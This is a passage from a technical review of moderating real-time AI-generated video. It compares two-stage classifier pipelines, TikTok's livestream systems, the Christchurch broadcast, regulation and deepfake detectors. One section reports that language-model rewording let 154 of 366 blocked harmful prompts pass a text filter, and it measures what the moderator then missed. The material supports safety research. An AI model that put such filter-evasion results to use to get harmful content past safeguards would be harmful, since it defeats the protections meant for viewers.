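where $T_1$ is the time the first stage takes, $T_2$ is the time the verifier takes, and $\rho$ is the share of the video that reaches the verifier. The same formula works for chunks. Cao and colleagues' verifier scored 5.3 frames of each harmless stream on average, or about 0.44 of its seven chunks, so $\rho$ is about 0.063. The average is then $1.8 + 0.063 \times 322$, or about 22 milliseconds per chunk instead of 322.

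The first stage also needs a low threshold because the verifier can't correct the first stage's misses. Zheng and colleagues require their first stage to send at least 95% of unusual frames to the verifier, even if it also sends many ordinary ones. On one dataset, a model that matches images with text met that standard while discarding more than half of all frames.

When harmful content lasts for several chunks of a stream, the first stage has more than one chance to flag it. Suppose it flags each harmful chunk with probability $r$, its errors are independent, and the verifier is always right. The viewer then sees an average of $(1-r)/r$ harmful chunks before the stream stops. With $r = 0.8$ and 12 frames per chunk, that is three frames. Real misses tend to cluster for the same reason that false alarms do, so the average would probably be higher.

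### How much harm gets through

Cao and colleagues compared several ways of allocating the same amount of verification. They measured it as the number of frames the verifier scores in a harmless stream, since most streams on a real service would be harmless. The other columns show exposure per unsafe stream, which was 46.25 frames with no defence.

| Frames scored per harmless stream | Video model on high-scoring chunks | Video model on random chunks | Frame detectors on high-scoring chunks |
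|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 4.47 | 42.70 | 10.02 |
| About 5 | 2.35 | 37.20 | 8.26 |
| About 10 | 1.49 | 31.37 | 7.68 |
| About 20 | 1.06 | 19.95 | 7.44 |
| About 40 | 0.91 | 7.69 | 7.27 |
| About 80 (every chunk) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 7.27 |

When the verifier scored 5.3 frames per harmless stream, the two-stage system let through 2.35 harmful frames. Running the video model on every chunk let through 1.44 fewer but took about 15 times as much scoring. When the verifier scored 40 frames per harmless stream, the difference disappeared, so on these streams an operator could halve the verifier's work without increasing exposure to harmful frames.

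The number of harmful frames left depends heavily on which chunks are checked. Random checking at the five-frame budget covered only about one chunk in 17 and left 37.20 harmful frames. Checking the start of every stream did better than random checking but missed harm that began later. On late violence, it left 32.34 harmful frames, compared with 3.71 for the two-stage system.

Human judgements support the ranking. Cao and colleagues recalculated exposure for the 70 complete streams in the audit, using the onset that people had chosen. Exposure was 48.6 frames for the undefended generator, 39.1 with random checks at the same budget, 3.1 with the two-stage system, and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk.

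The exact amount of exposure left by the two-stage system is less certain, because estimates vary with the labels used. The system left about 5% of the original exposure by the automatic labels, 6% by human judgement and 2% (0.66 of 28.84 frames) by SafeWatch-8B's labels. When the researchers made SafeWatch-8B flag harmless chunks as often as the original labels did, the estimate rose to 16% (9.85 of 61.29 frames). The system still did far better than random checks, which left 52.70 frames by those stricter labels.

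The exposure of 2.35 frames may also reflect a lucky training run. When Cao and colleagues retrained the same small network from three other random starting points, the exposure was between 3.17 and 4.36 frames. They had fixed the original network before running these variants, so they didn't select it for its result. Still, an operator who repeated the procedure should expect an exposure above three frames.

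### Where frame order matters

Training the small network on shuffled chunks made it sensitive to order. It scored a harmful chunk higher than a shuffled copy 81.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a version without that training. But learning order did not reduce the number of harmful frames left. The retrained networks that learned order left 3.17 to 4.36, versions without the training left 2.37 to 3.36, and versions that couldn't use order at all left 2.22 to 3.62. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of a chunk, which lasts only three quarters of a second.

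The results indicate that the verifier, rather than the first stage, needs temporal information. Replacing the video model with frame detectors as the verifier, at the same budget, raised exposure from 2.35 frames to 8.26. Most of this exposure came from the detectors' own errors. They left 7.27 frames even when they checked every chunk before its release, so the first stage's misses account for only about one of the 8.26. With the video model as the verifier, its own errors account for 0.91 frames and the first stage's misses for 1.44.

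As in the earlier comparison of the two moderators, the video model may verify better only because it is better at recognising harmful images, not because it uses the order of the frames.

The first stage was weaker at detecting harm that depends on a sequence of actions. With a five-frame budget, the two-stage system left 23% of the original exposure to sequential harm, compared with 4% for harm in the picture itself. With 20 frames, the shares fell to 6% and 2%. The verifier could therefore recognise much of the sequential harm once it received the right chunks, but the small network's score often crossed the threshold too late. Giving either stage several chunks at a time might help with slower actions, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

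### Timings

In this study, the frame detectors took 2,457 milliseconds per chunk and the video model took 322, so the detectors, as tested, were too slow to serve as a quick first check for deciding when to run the video model. The frame moderator ran several detectors on each frame, which probably explains much of the difference.

The study's timings for whole streams suggest a smaller gap. The detectors took 4.55 seconds per stream when they scored every frame, and the video model took 1.85 seconds. After adjusting for how many frames each scored before a stream stopped, the detectors took only about twice as long. Cao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the video model was faster by both measures.

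Zheng and colleagues found the opposite. Their video language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, took 8.48 seconds to process ten frames, while YOLOv10-L, a network that finds objects in single frames, took 0.43 seconds. Video language models produce text piece by piece, so long answers are slow. Zheng and colleagues use theirs to write descriptions, whereas a verifier only needs to give a verdict. An operator therefore has to time the models and instructions it plans to use, because a frame detector isn't always faster than a video model.

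The generator took 1.87 seconds per chunk: 996 milliseconds to remove noise, 249 to update its memory and 629 to decode. Scoring the hidden state added 1.8 milliseconds. A harmless stream waited an average of 0.14 seconds for the verifier, which is small compared with 13.1 seconds of generation but would be a larger share on a faster setup. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports 15.38 frames per second for the same generator, or 0.78 seconds per 12-frame chunk. At that speed, each call to the verifier would lengthen the wait for the chunk by about 41%.

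The benchmark also greatly understates the time saved. Across all its streams, total time averaged 5.71 seconds with the two-stage system and 5.80 seconds with the verifier running on every chunk. More than 60% of the streams had unsafe prompts, and both systems saved time by stopping harmful streams early.

The two-stage system would save more time on a service where nearly all streams are harmless. The verifier takes about 2.25 seconds to check all seven chunks of a harmless stream, compared with an average of 0.14 seconds in the two-stage system. One copy of the verifier could then serve about 35 five-second streams at once instead of two, if requests never coincided. But the operator would still have to keep that copy in memory. In the study, the verifier occupied 15.8 GB, compared with 13.8 GB for the generator and 9 MB for the small network.

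### Where the first stage misses harm

On streams three times as long, the two-stage system let through 8.78 harmful frames, compared with 2.09 when the video model ran on every chunk. The verifier still scored only about seven frames per harmless stream, a much smaller share of the video than before. When Cao and colleagues raised that to 19.7 frames, the number of harmful frames shown fell to 3.76, less than 3% of the 134.01 shown by the undefended generator. The longer streams therefore mainly required the verifier to score more frames.

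A request that changes partway through causes a more serious problem, because the hidden state changes later than the picture. The two-stage system left 6.63 harmful frames, closer to the 9.66 left by random checks than to the 1.48 left by running the verifier on every chunk. It reduced violent frames from 16.10 to 6.87, but pornographic frames only from 16.73 to 12.96. Changing the request during play is one of the main uses of these generators, so this weakness matters more than the average on fixed prompts suggests. An operator could run the verifier on every chunk for a few seconds after each change, though the study doesn't test that.

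The first stage is also weaker on streams whose requests don't mention harm, as the earlier comparison with the frame moderator showed. Cao and colleagues retrained it on about half of those streams and tested it on the rest. Exposure fell from 3.89 frames to between 2.64 and 2.81, close to the 2.03 frames when the video model checked every chunk. The weakness therefore came largely from the training data, which an operator can add to as it discovers new kinds of misuse.

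The researchers also had a language model reword the 366 requests that the text filter had blocked, and 154 of them then passed. The resulting streams contained 14.93 harmful frames on average, and the two-stage system left 2.59. But when the harmful content began immediately, the system removed none of the 6.29 frames of disturbing imagery and left 5.36 of the 5.79 frames of sequential action. The video model also failed on the disturbing imagery when it ran on every chunk, so a better first stage alone wouldn't fix that failure.

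Users who keep retrying could see more harmful frames. When Cao and colleagues allowed up to four attempts at each unsafe prompt, the harmful frames shown across all attempts rose to 8.28 with the two-stage system and 2.34 with the video model on every chunk. An operator that treats every restart as a new stream would miss this increase.

It is also unclear how well the system would work with other generators. On LongLive, the original small network left 2.40 frames but exceeded its checking budget. Resetting the threshold to meet the budget raised this to 4.23, and retraining the network on LongLive lowered it to 3.57. Cao and colleagues tested only generators in the Wan2.1 family. A generator built differently would have a different hidden state, so an operator would probably have to train a new first stage, which might rank chunks less well.

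### Letting the cheap model decide clear cases

In some two-stage systems, the first stage can also classify material as harmful without running the second. Kramár and colleagues do this for text requests to Google's Gemini. Their small model classifies a request when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the roughly 8% in between. One such combination had a lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

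For a live stream, trusting very high scores without running the verifier would save some computation, but the verifier could no longer catch confident mistakes. It wouldn't reduce viewers' exposure in Cao and colleagues' system, which already withholds a flagged chunk while the verifier examines it.

*SafeLens*, the moderator for finished clips, also runs its slow second stage only when its fast first stage is not confident. Nahin and colleagues report that the fast stage takes 0.04 seconds and the slow one, which writes out its reasoning, takes 5.02. Together they average 1.76 seconds, so roughly a third of clips need the slow stage. On generated video, the combination and the slow stage alone both had an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 73.1% for the fast stage. But the slow stage wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless clips, compared with 12.4% for the fast stage, so it may be a poor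 choice for deciding whether to interrupt a stream even though it is more accurate overall.

### Waiting for more context

Cao and colleagues' verifier has to decide from one chunk. *StreamSense* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for conventional livestreams that can also postpone its decision. Once per second, a small network processes the past 32 seconds of images, speech and sound. The system then either accepts the network's answer or sends the case to a vision-language model. If that model is unsure, the system waits for more evidence.

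Two changing confidence thresholds limit how long the system can rely on the small network or wait for the large model to reach a decision. The small network's threshold rises with the time since the large model's last decision, and after 18 seconds the system must run the large model. The large model's threshold falls each time it delays, and after six delays it must produce a decision.

On videos containing hateful and other offensive material, StreamSense reached an F1 score of 72.06, averaged over the offensive and normal classes. The large model alone reached 68.51 and the small network alone 63.94. StreamSense used the large model for 27% of its decisions, and 17% of all decisions ended in a delay. It took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.8 for the large model alone.

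Without the option to wait, its score was 68.67, so nearly all of the improvement over the large model came from waiting. Wang, Ji and colleagues don't say how they score seconds when the system gives no answer. If they leave those seconds out, some of the improvement comes from avoiding the hardest moments.

The result also provides little evidence about visual order. The large model receives only the current frame and recent text, so waiting mainly adds more speech. With images alone, StreamSense scored 66.10. Waiting for another chunk might help a generated-video moderator tell climbing over a railing from leaning on it, but this experiment didn't test such cases.

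The F1 score doesn't account for the effects of delay. If the stream keeps playing during six one-second delays, a viewer could see 144 harmful frames at 24 frames per second. If the system holds the video instead, the viewer waits six seconds. A moderator could allow a short delay only when the scene isn't yet harmful, and stop the video immediately if a frame is harmful by itself.

### A two-stage system at TikTok

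*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system that TikTok uses on uploaded videos. The first stage compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk examples and passes on only videos that resemble one, which removes 97.5% of the traffic. A video language model then answers yes-or-no questions about the remaining videos, and the system converts the probability of the model's answer into a score. According to the published summary, the system uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video.

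In a live trial covering 12 kinds of violation, TikTok took automatic action on an average of 41.27% more videos, and precision improved by 19.16%. The increase in actions ranged from 22% to 66% depending on the violation. The trial compared the system with TikTok's existing moderation, so it doesn't show how much harm the system would have caught by running the large model on every video.

The offline test doesn't show this either. Wang, Shi and colleagues drew its 50,000 examples from videos the first stage had forwarded, so harmful videos it had discarded couldn't count as misses. They acknowledge that the first stage can miss violations. To measure those misses, an operator could send a random sample of low-scoring videos or chunks to the verifier and have people review the verdicts. A platform for uploaded videos can still remove any violations the audit finds, but on a live stream the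 audit can only help set a better threshold for later viewers.

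## What livestream moderation has shown

Platforms have moderated live video made by people for years. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu et al., 2026) describes in detail the separate system TikTok uses for live broadcasts, which has processed millions of hours of video. A streamer may broadcast to thousands of strangers for hours, while a generated stream may have one viewer and last a few seconds.

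### Two checks on every 20 seconds

TikTok's system cuts a stream into 20-second clips, extracts frames, sound and text from each, and analyses every clip independently. It runs two checks in parallel.

The faster check is a small classifier. An image network processes the frames, a speech network processes the sound, and further layers combine the results into scores for a fixed list of violations. These are mostly unauthorized rebroadcasts of sports events, TV shows, films and music videos, so the classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well TikTok detects nudity or violence.

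The slower check detects content that resembles known violations. It retrieves the most similar clips from an index of past cases, and a second model then compares their frames and transcribed speech with the livestream's. Comparing speech helps because unrelated livestreams often share backgrounds and screen layouts. This check adds about 22% to the classifier's coverage.

The classifier takes 0.42 seconds per clip on average, and only 1% of clips take longer than a second. Matching takes about 4 seconds on average. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the clip to finish. If harm starts at a random point in a clip, the clip runs for another 10 seconds on average. At 24 frames per second, the viewer would see about 250 harmful frames before the classifier finishes and about 335 before matching finishes, compared with fewer than 24 by Runway's account of its own system.

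The system needs little computing power because it uses long clips. A classifier of this size can process 87 clips per second on one graphics processor, and each stream supplies a new clip only every 20 seconds, so one processor could cover about 1,700 streams.

Yew and colleagues measure accuracy by setting the threshold so that a given share of flagged clips are real violations, then counting how many violations the classifier catches.

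| Classifier | Violations caught at 80% precision | Violations caught at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frames only | 44.5% | 13.6% |
| Small, frames and sound | 57.2% | 39.7% |
| Small, frames and sound, trained to imitate the large model (the version in use) | 66.7% | 47.4% |
| Large, frames only | 70.3% | 35.7% |
| Large, frames and sound | 70.7% | 55.0% |

Adding sound nearly triples the number of violations the small classifier catches at 90% precision. It also helps the large model at 90% precision, but makes almost no difference at 80%. Film dialogue and match commentary are easy to recognise from sound, so adding it may help less with other violations.

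The large model is too expensive for TikTok to run on every stream. A general-purpose model that hasn't been trained for this task isn't a substitute. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) of 8.3%, compared with 75.8% for the classifier in use. Gemini 2.5 Pro is old now, and it couldn't determine from the picture alone whether a streamer has the rights to a football match.

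TikTok acts automatically only at the threshold for 90% precision, where one flag in ten is wrong. Human moderators check less certain detections, at 70% to 85% precision, before TikTok acts. Streamers can also appeal to a human team. On a service with fewer violations, the same threshold would give lower precision, as in the earlier base-rate calculation.

### How livestream moderators use time

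A single matching clip can be a coincidence, so TikTok also checks whether several matches line up in time. Suppose that clips at times $q_i$ and $q_x$ in the livestream match clips at times $c_j$ and $c_y$ in a known violation. The matches support each other if

$$|(q_i - q_x) - (c_j - c_y)| < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For example, a clip 5 minutes into the livestream might match a film at 40 minutes. If the next clip, 20 seconds later, matches the film at 40 minutes and 20 seconds, both gaps are 20 seconds and the matches line up. If it matches the film at 12 minutes, they don't. The system counts the matches that line up and averages their scores.

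Without this step, the matching check correctly flagged 0.35% of the material in one test and wrongly flagged 0.04%. The longest setting, 15, reduced wrong flags to 0.01% and correct flags only to 0.34%. If that setting counts 20-second clips, the system needs five minutes of matching video, so it could catch a pirated film but would miss brief nudity.

Averaging scores over a five-minute sliding window raised recall from 62.9% to 70.6% at 85% precision but lowered it from 47.4% to 46.1% at 90% precision. Yew and colleagues label this a test of matching, although the recall figures before averaging are identical to the classifier's.

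The alignment rule depends on scene order, so a film with its scenes shuffled would fail it. But the rule can only confirm that a stream is a copy, not recognise a new sequence of actions as dangerous. Yew and colleagues don't report testing the classifier on shuffled frames, so it's unclear whether the classifier uses frame order within a clip. They list temporal modelling of whole streams as future work.

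Order and timing play a larger part in detecting fraud on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. In *Live or Lie*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe streamers who work with planted viewers to win people's trust and send them to scams elsewhere. Each comment or gift looks harmless, and the pattern appears only over time and across several accounts. Their model analyses what people do and write, not the video images. It groups each user's actions by time slot, keeps them in order and learns how the groups relate.

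A generated stream with one viewer has a sequence of instructions, though no planted accounts. A user could ask for a balcony, then a person beside the railing, then a step forward. A moderator that keeps earlier instructions could interpret the last one in context without processing any more video. Nobody has shown that the Douyin method works on such sequences.

### Trials on live traffic

TikTok tested upgrades to both checks on live traffic for a few weeks. Replacing an older, picture-only classifier reduced views of violating streams by 1.2% and time spent watching them by 2.7%. Upgrading the matching check reduced views of unwanted streams by another 0.6%. The 95% confidence interval Yew and colleagues give for the 1.2% figure is 0.087% to 0.148%, which doesn't contain 1.2%, but the interval may be in percentage points instead of a relative change.

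In a longer experiment, the classifier reduced views of unwanted livestreams by about 4%, and matching reduced them by a further 2% to 4%.

These reductions are small for a classifier that catches two thirds of violating clips at 80% precision. One likely reason is that TikTok's automatic threshold is stricter. User reports and other checks may also catch many of the same streams. If a view counts as soon as someone opens a stream, cutting the stream off 20 seconds later doesn't remove the view. Watch time is a better measure of exposure, and it fell more than twice as much as views in the one trial that reports both.

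### Sampled frames and lost sound

A model that receives several frames together can still miss harm that occurs between them. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a moderation model for short videos from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The model samples frames at even intervals and writes a description of the video that highlights possible violations. Other models then use the description, or the numerical representation behind it, to decide what to do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss a violation that appears in a single frame if it doesn't sample that frame.

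The description can also leave out harm that was in the sampled frames. On ByteDance's benchmark, UNIVID's descriptions included 54.3% of the events that made a video a violation, compared with 55.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also helped to score the test, and 36.1% for GPT-4.1. Commercial models sometimes refuse to describe harmful material, which explains part of GPT-4.1's shortfall. An operator that uses such a model as a verifier should therefore hold a chunk when the model gives no answer.

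In a simulated evaluation, the new system reduced the share of views that went to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%, and ByteDance's measure of excessive enforcement from 35.4% to 22.3%. Neither result comes from livestreams. Because the system replaced more than 1,000 separate models, the results also don't show how much any one change contributed.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, studied moderation failures on TikTok videos and livestreams. A transcript omits tone of voice, screams and background noise, so a moderator that relies on it can miss a violation. It can also penalise a harmless video because risky words look worse in writing than they sound in context.

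Ye and colleagues compared a model that received transcripts with one that received audio. They scored both models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more violations with fewer false alarms. A random detector would score about 0.12 on the sexual material and 0.08 on the violent material.

| Input and training | Sexual violations | Violent violations |
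|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Sound, rest of the model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Sound, whole model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

The improvement on sexual violations is clear because the 95% intervals for the first and last rows don't overlap, but the intervals for violence overlap considerably. Retraining accounts for much of the gain. Ye and colleagues note that the test can't separate the value of tone and noise from the effect of transcription errors.

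Better transcription didn't guarantee better moderation. With the same training budget, a model trained mainly to recognise words made fewer transcription errors than one trained more on questions about sound, but it scored lower on sexual violations (0.459 versus 0.565).

The moderators Cao and colleagues tested use only the picture, while OpenAI's system for Sora 2 scans transcripts of the audio. Both could miss a generated character's threatening tone of voice if the words and frames were ordinary. Because sound unfolds over time, a moderator may need a sequence of audio even when one frame is enough for the picture.

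### The Christchurch broadcast

In March 2019 a gunman streamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook Live. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, explains why the company's systems missed the broadcast. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, but by then people had viewed it about 4,000 times.

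Rosen attributed the failure to a lack of training data. Facebook's systems needed thousands of examples of a kind of content to recognise it, and footage like this was rare. He also worried about false alarms, because livestreamed video games can look similar. If the system flagged thousands of them, reviewers might miss a real attack. An adviser from the human-rights group Witness told Good Morning America that even a well-trained system would produce many false positives.

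Information about frame order might not have helped the moderator tell real footage of a shooting from game animation, because both can unfold in the same order. On a generated stream everything is synthetic, so that distinction no longer separates permitted violence from prohibited violence. The operator needs a policy on how much realistic violence to allow, and its moderator needs examples of both what the policy permits and what it prohibits.

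Newer models may need fewer examples. Yang and colleagues trained a small detector for dangerous trends, using fewer than 50 examples and data UNIVID had already computed. On one trend involving dangerous behaviour at school, it caught 86.7% of violations, compared with 56.7% without UNIVID's data. But this evaluation was also simulated, and examples of children copying a stunt accumulate much faster than examples of terrorist attacks.

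Copies of the video kept spreading after the live broadcast ended. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million at upload and removed another 300,000 after people had posted them. It found more than 800 visually distinct versions, including screen recordings and footage of screens filmed with phones, and used the soundtrack to identify some whose picture no longer matched the original. Runway's final scan prevents users from downloading a prohibited video, but they can still record the screen during the stream.

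### Current figures and rules

TikTok suspended 42.8 million livestream sessions in the last quarter of 2025, a third more than in the previous quarter, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. The suspension rate reached a record 2.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to B360 Nepal's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 community guidelines enforcement report*. TikTok also warned the streamer or removed earnings in another 58.2 million sessions, and it restored 4.2 million sessions after review.

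These figures don't show how often TikTok stops streams by mistake, because the 2.7% includes streams it was right to stop and the restored sessions include only the mistakes that a review found. It's also unclear how many of the restored sessions TikTok had suspended rather than only penalised. Restoring a session may clear the streamer's record, but it doesn't bring back viewers who have left.

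Meta has begun using AI to help measure how much prohibited content remains on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. This raises the same concern as the automatic labels in the streaming study. If the measuring model and the moderator share a weakness, the figures will understate how much prohibited content viewers see.

Regulators have focused more on user reports, staffing and known material than on how classifiers process video. In 2025, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, proposed that livestreaming services be able to identify user reports about a risk of imminent physical harm and keep human moderators available at all times. Its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) recommends that services prepare for surges of illegal content, such as those that can follow a streamed attack, and that some set up a dedicated channel for the police.

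In November 2026 the minister responsible laid further changes before Parliament. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explains that the changes recommend technology to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, as well as matching against databases of known material. Detecting unidentified images is more relevant to generated video, because a newly generated image won't be in a database. But the duties Murray describes apply to search services and services where users encounter one another's content, and a generator whose output only one person sees doesn't clearly fit either category.

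### How generated streams differ

Broadcasters can delay a signal because most viewers don't know exactly when an event happened. Some people asked Facebook to do the same after Christchurch. Rosen rejected the idea, arguing that there were too many live broadcasts for a delay to help and that it would slow the user reports that let Facebook alert emergency services. Both objections are weaker for a generated stream, because an automatic check can use the delay and there is usually no victim to rescue.

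A viewer of generated video is waiting for a response, so TikTok's 20-second clips would be far too long for a check before release. They would also be too long for a check after release in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, because its five-second streams would end before the first clip was complete.

The operator of a video generator can check the user's request and the model's internal state, whereas a livestream platform receives only the picture and sound from a camera that has already captured the event. However, Cao and colleagues point out that prompt filters don't run when people use the open versions of the generators they studied. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out the other checks too.

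Platforms also rely on their audiences. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, describe a moderation system for the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou that learns from viewers' reactions. To find harmful examples, they looked for videos with more than 30 reports, a dislike rate above 50%, or at least 2,000 plays and mostly negative comments. A private generated stream can't produce any of these signals. Its only viewer may have asked for the harmful content and so be unlikely to report it.

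An operator cannot easily use audience size to decide which private streams a person should review first. Even if a reviewer were available, a short stream could end before they opened it. Human review would still be useful afterwards for correcting labels and deciding whether to suspend an account.

The operator has one advantage over Facebook in 2019 because it can generate examples of rare harm. Cao and colleagues created 997 streams from unsafe prompts and 600 harmless streams for their full benchmark. An operator could do the same whenever it changed its generator, so its moderator would learn from the kind of video it has to classify. This wouldn't work for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to create even for training a classifier.

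## What deepfake detection has shown

Deepfakes are videos, images or sounds that people have generated or altered with AI. Researchers were comparing single-frame and sequence-based methods of detecting them long before live generated video existed. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that a detector estimates whether a recording looks more like natural capture or synthetic generation. The moderator of a video generator, however, already knows that every frame is synthetic and has to decide whether it is harmful. A perfect deepfake detector would flag every stream, including the harmless ones. The research is still useful for comparing ways of processing frames and for showing how long a detector may have to wait for evidence that appears only over time.

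### Signs in one frame and signs over time

A frame-level deepfake detector checks a single image for traces of manipulation, such as unnatural skin texture or a visible edge around a swapped face. It usually scores a whole video by averaging the scores of its frames.

Some fakes are easier to recognise in motion. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a face-swapping method that works on one frame at a time. Anyone watching the video notices the swap immediately, but the individual frames look more realistic and could fool a frame-level detector.

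Temporal detectors look for this kind of inconsistency. *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (2021) presents FTCN, a network that first detects flicker between neighbouring frames and then subtler changes over a longer period. In *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling*, Benhama, Allili and Hamadene (2026) follow one face through 20 consecutive frames. They take 68 measurements of its colour, texture, shape and compression in each frame, and a network checks whether these drift or jump in ways they would not for a real face. Other detectors look for the slight changes in skin colour that blood flow causes with each pulse.

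### Frame scores in the 2020 challenges

Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge with more than 100,000 clips of paid actors and a hidden test set of 10,000 videos. According to Meta AI, the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, reached only 65.18% accuracy on the hidden set. It had ranked fourth on the public test set, where the other four leading entries had ranked between 6th and 37th.

Seferbekov's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, say that he scored 32 frames per video with an image network. He replaced the plain average with a rule of thumb, which lowered one model's error on the public leaderboard from 0.25 to 0.22. Notes on Hugging Face, apparently from the third-placed team NtechLab, describe an average that gives more weight to confident predictions. A simple version is

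$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = |p_i - 0.5|$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that frame $i$ is fake. If four frames score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.7 and the weighted one is 0.9. This works because blurred faces and faces in profile tend to score near 0.5, so they hardly count.

The same weighting would not help a moderator find brief harm. If 23 harmless frames score 0.02 and one harmful frame scores 0.98, all 24 scores are equally far from 0.5 and get equal weight. The weighted average is therefore 0.06, the same as the plain average.

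Simple averaging also did well in a second competition that year. *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021) reports that the highest-scoring entry, which was also the fastest, used three image models on 15 evenly spaced frames and averaged the results.

Averaging doesn't always help. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) cites one detector whose accuracy rose from 89% on single frames to 97% on whole videos, and another whose accuracy fell from 93% to 92%. Neither an average nor a vote can correct a mistake that the detector repeats throughout a video.

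### From still images to video frames

The most direct test of image detectors on video is *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of 97,548 videos from four existing datasets. Two of the datasets contain faces, mostly face swaps, and two contain fully generated video of many subjects. The researchers tested twelve image detectors and eight video detectors, mostly as their creators had released them.

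Ten of the twelve image detectors did worse on single frames from the videos than on a set of about 104,000 still images, half of them fake. NPR's AUC fell from 0.922 on still images to 0.554 on frames, close to chance. UniFD did best on frames, with an AUC of 0.718. The two detectors that improved, Patch and DeFake, had scored below chance on still images and stayed below 0.6 on frames.

The table shows six of the twelve. The last two columns average the results on the four datasets.

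| Image detector | Still images | Single video frames | Whole videos, best simple rule | Whole videos, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.988 | 0.711 | 0.802 | 0.938 |
| UniFD | 0.937 | 0.718 | 0.770 | 0.803 |
| DRCT | 0.773 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.922 |
| DMID | 0.955 | 0.674 | 0.748 | 0.838 |
| NPR | 0.922 | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.802 |
| Patch | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.657 | 0.893 |

Li and colleagues attribute much of the decline to motion blur, differences in resolution, and distortions from generating and encoding video. But the still images and videos also contained different kinds of fakes. The images came from image generators, while many of the videos were face swaps, in which most of each frame is real. With its best rule for combining frames, DMID reached 0.994 on one set of fully generated videos, which shows that it could handle video frames, but only 0.509 on a set of face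 swaps.

The video detectors also did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of fakes, even though they read several frames. D3 scored 0.944 on one set of generated videos and 0.490 on the same face swaps. FTCN, trained on faces, scored 0.953 on one set of faces and 0.644 on those generated videos.

Li and colleagues tried six ways of turning an image detector's frame scores into one score for the whole video: taking the score of one random frame, or the mean, median, maximum, minimum or variance of the scores. The best method differed between detectors. RINE scored 0.686 with the variance and 0.802 with the minimum, about the same as the best video detector, FTCN, which scored 0.800. This comparison slightly favours RINE because the researchers chose the best method for each image detector from its test results.

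Judging a video by its lowest frame score works for deepfakes because every frame of a generated video is fake, so even the least suspicious one should score fairly high. The same rule would work badly for moderation, where a stream can turn harmful halfway through and would still pass because of its harmless opening.

### Training image detectors on video frames

Li and colleagues then adapted the image detectors in two steps. First, they trained each one further on about 405,000 real and fake video frames, which improved the frame-level AUC of all twelve. Then they calculated all six summaries of each video's frame scores and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to combine them into one verdict. Although none of the adapted detectors uses the order of the frames, eleven of the twelve beat FTCN's average of 0.800, and RINE reached 0.938.

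This is weaker evidence against temporal detectors than it seems, because the researchers didn't retrain most of the video detectors, while the extra frames for the image detectors included material from the training half of one of the test datasets. The comparison is fairer on faces, because FTCN and the other face-focused video detectors had trained on the same collection of face swaps that supplied nearly half of the extra frames. Neither approach had a clear advantage there. The best video detector scored 0.921 on one set of faces and 0.953 on the other, and the best adapted image detector scored 0.908 and 0.966.

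Adaptation also had drawbacks. DMID's score fell to 0.906 on the generated videos where it had reached 0.994. Some of the adapted detectors were slow. One needed more than 16 seconds per input, compared with 12 milliseconds for FTCN, although another needed only 4 milliseconds.

In a test closer to live moderation, Li and colleagues edited one set of face swaps so that only 20% of the frames in each fake video were fake. Every detector they tested did worse. FTCN fell from 0.889 to 0.512, and the adapted RINE, the best detector overall, fell from 0.859 to 0.461, below chance. The adapted Patch did best, at 0.772. The random forest had probably learned from videos that were fake throughout, where a low minimum is good evidence that a video is real. A moderation rule trained on streams that are harmful throughout could miss brief harm for the same reason.

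### Would image moderators lose accuracy too?

*FakeI2V-Bench* doesn't test any classifier for harmful content, and no published study seems to have compared one moderation classifier on still images and on matching frames of generated video. There is reason to expect moderation classifiers to lose less accuracy on video than deepfake detectors do. Deepfake detectors often rely on faint traces that blur and compression can erase. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MTOR*, describe one image detector, NPR, as detecting traces that a network leaves when it enlarges an image, and another, FID, as shuffling patches of the picture so that what it shows won't influence the result. A nudity classifier depends on what the picture shows, which usually survives some blur.

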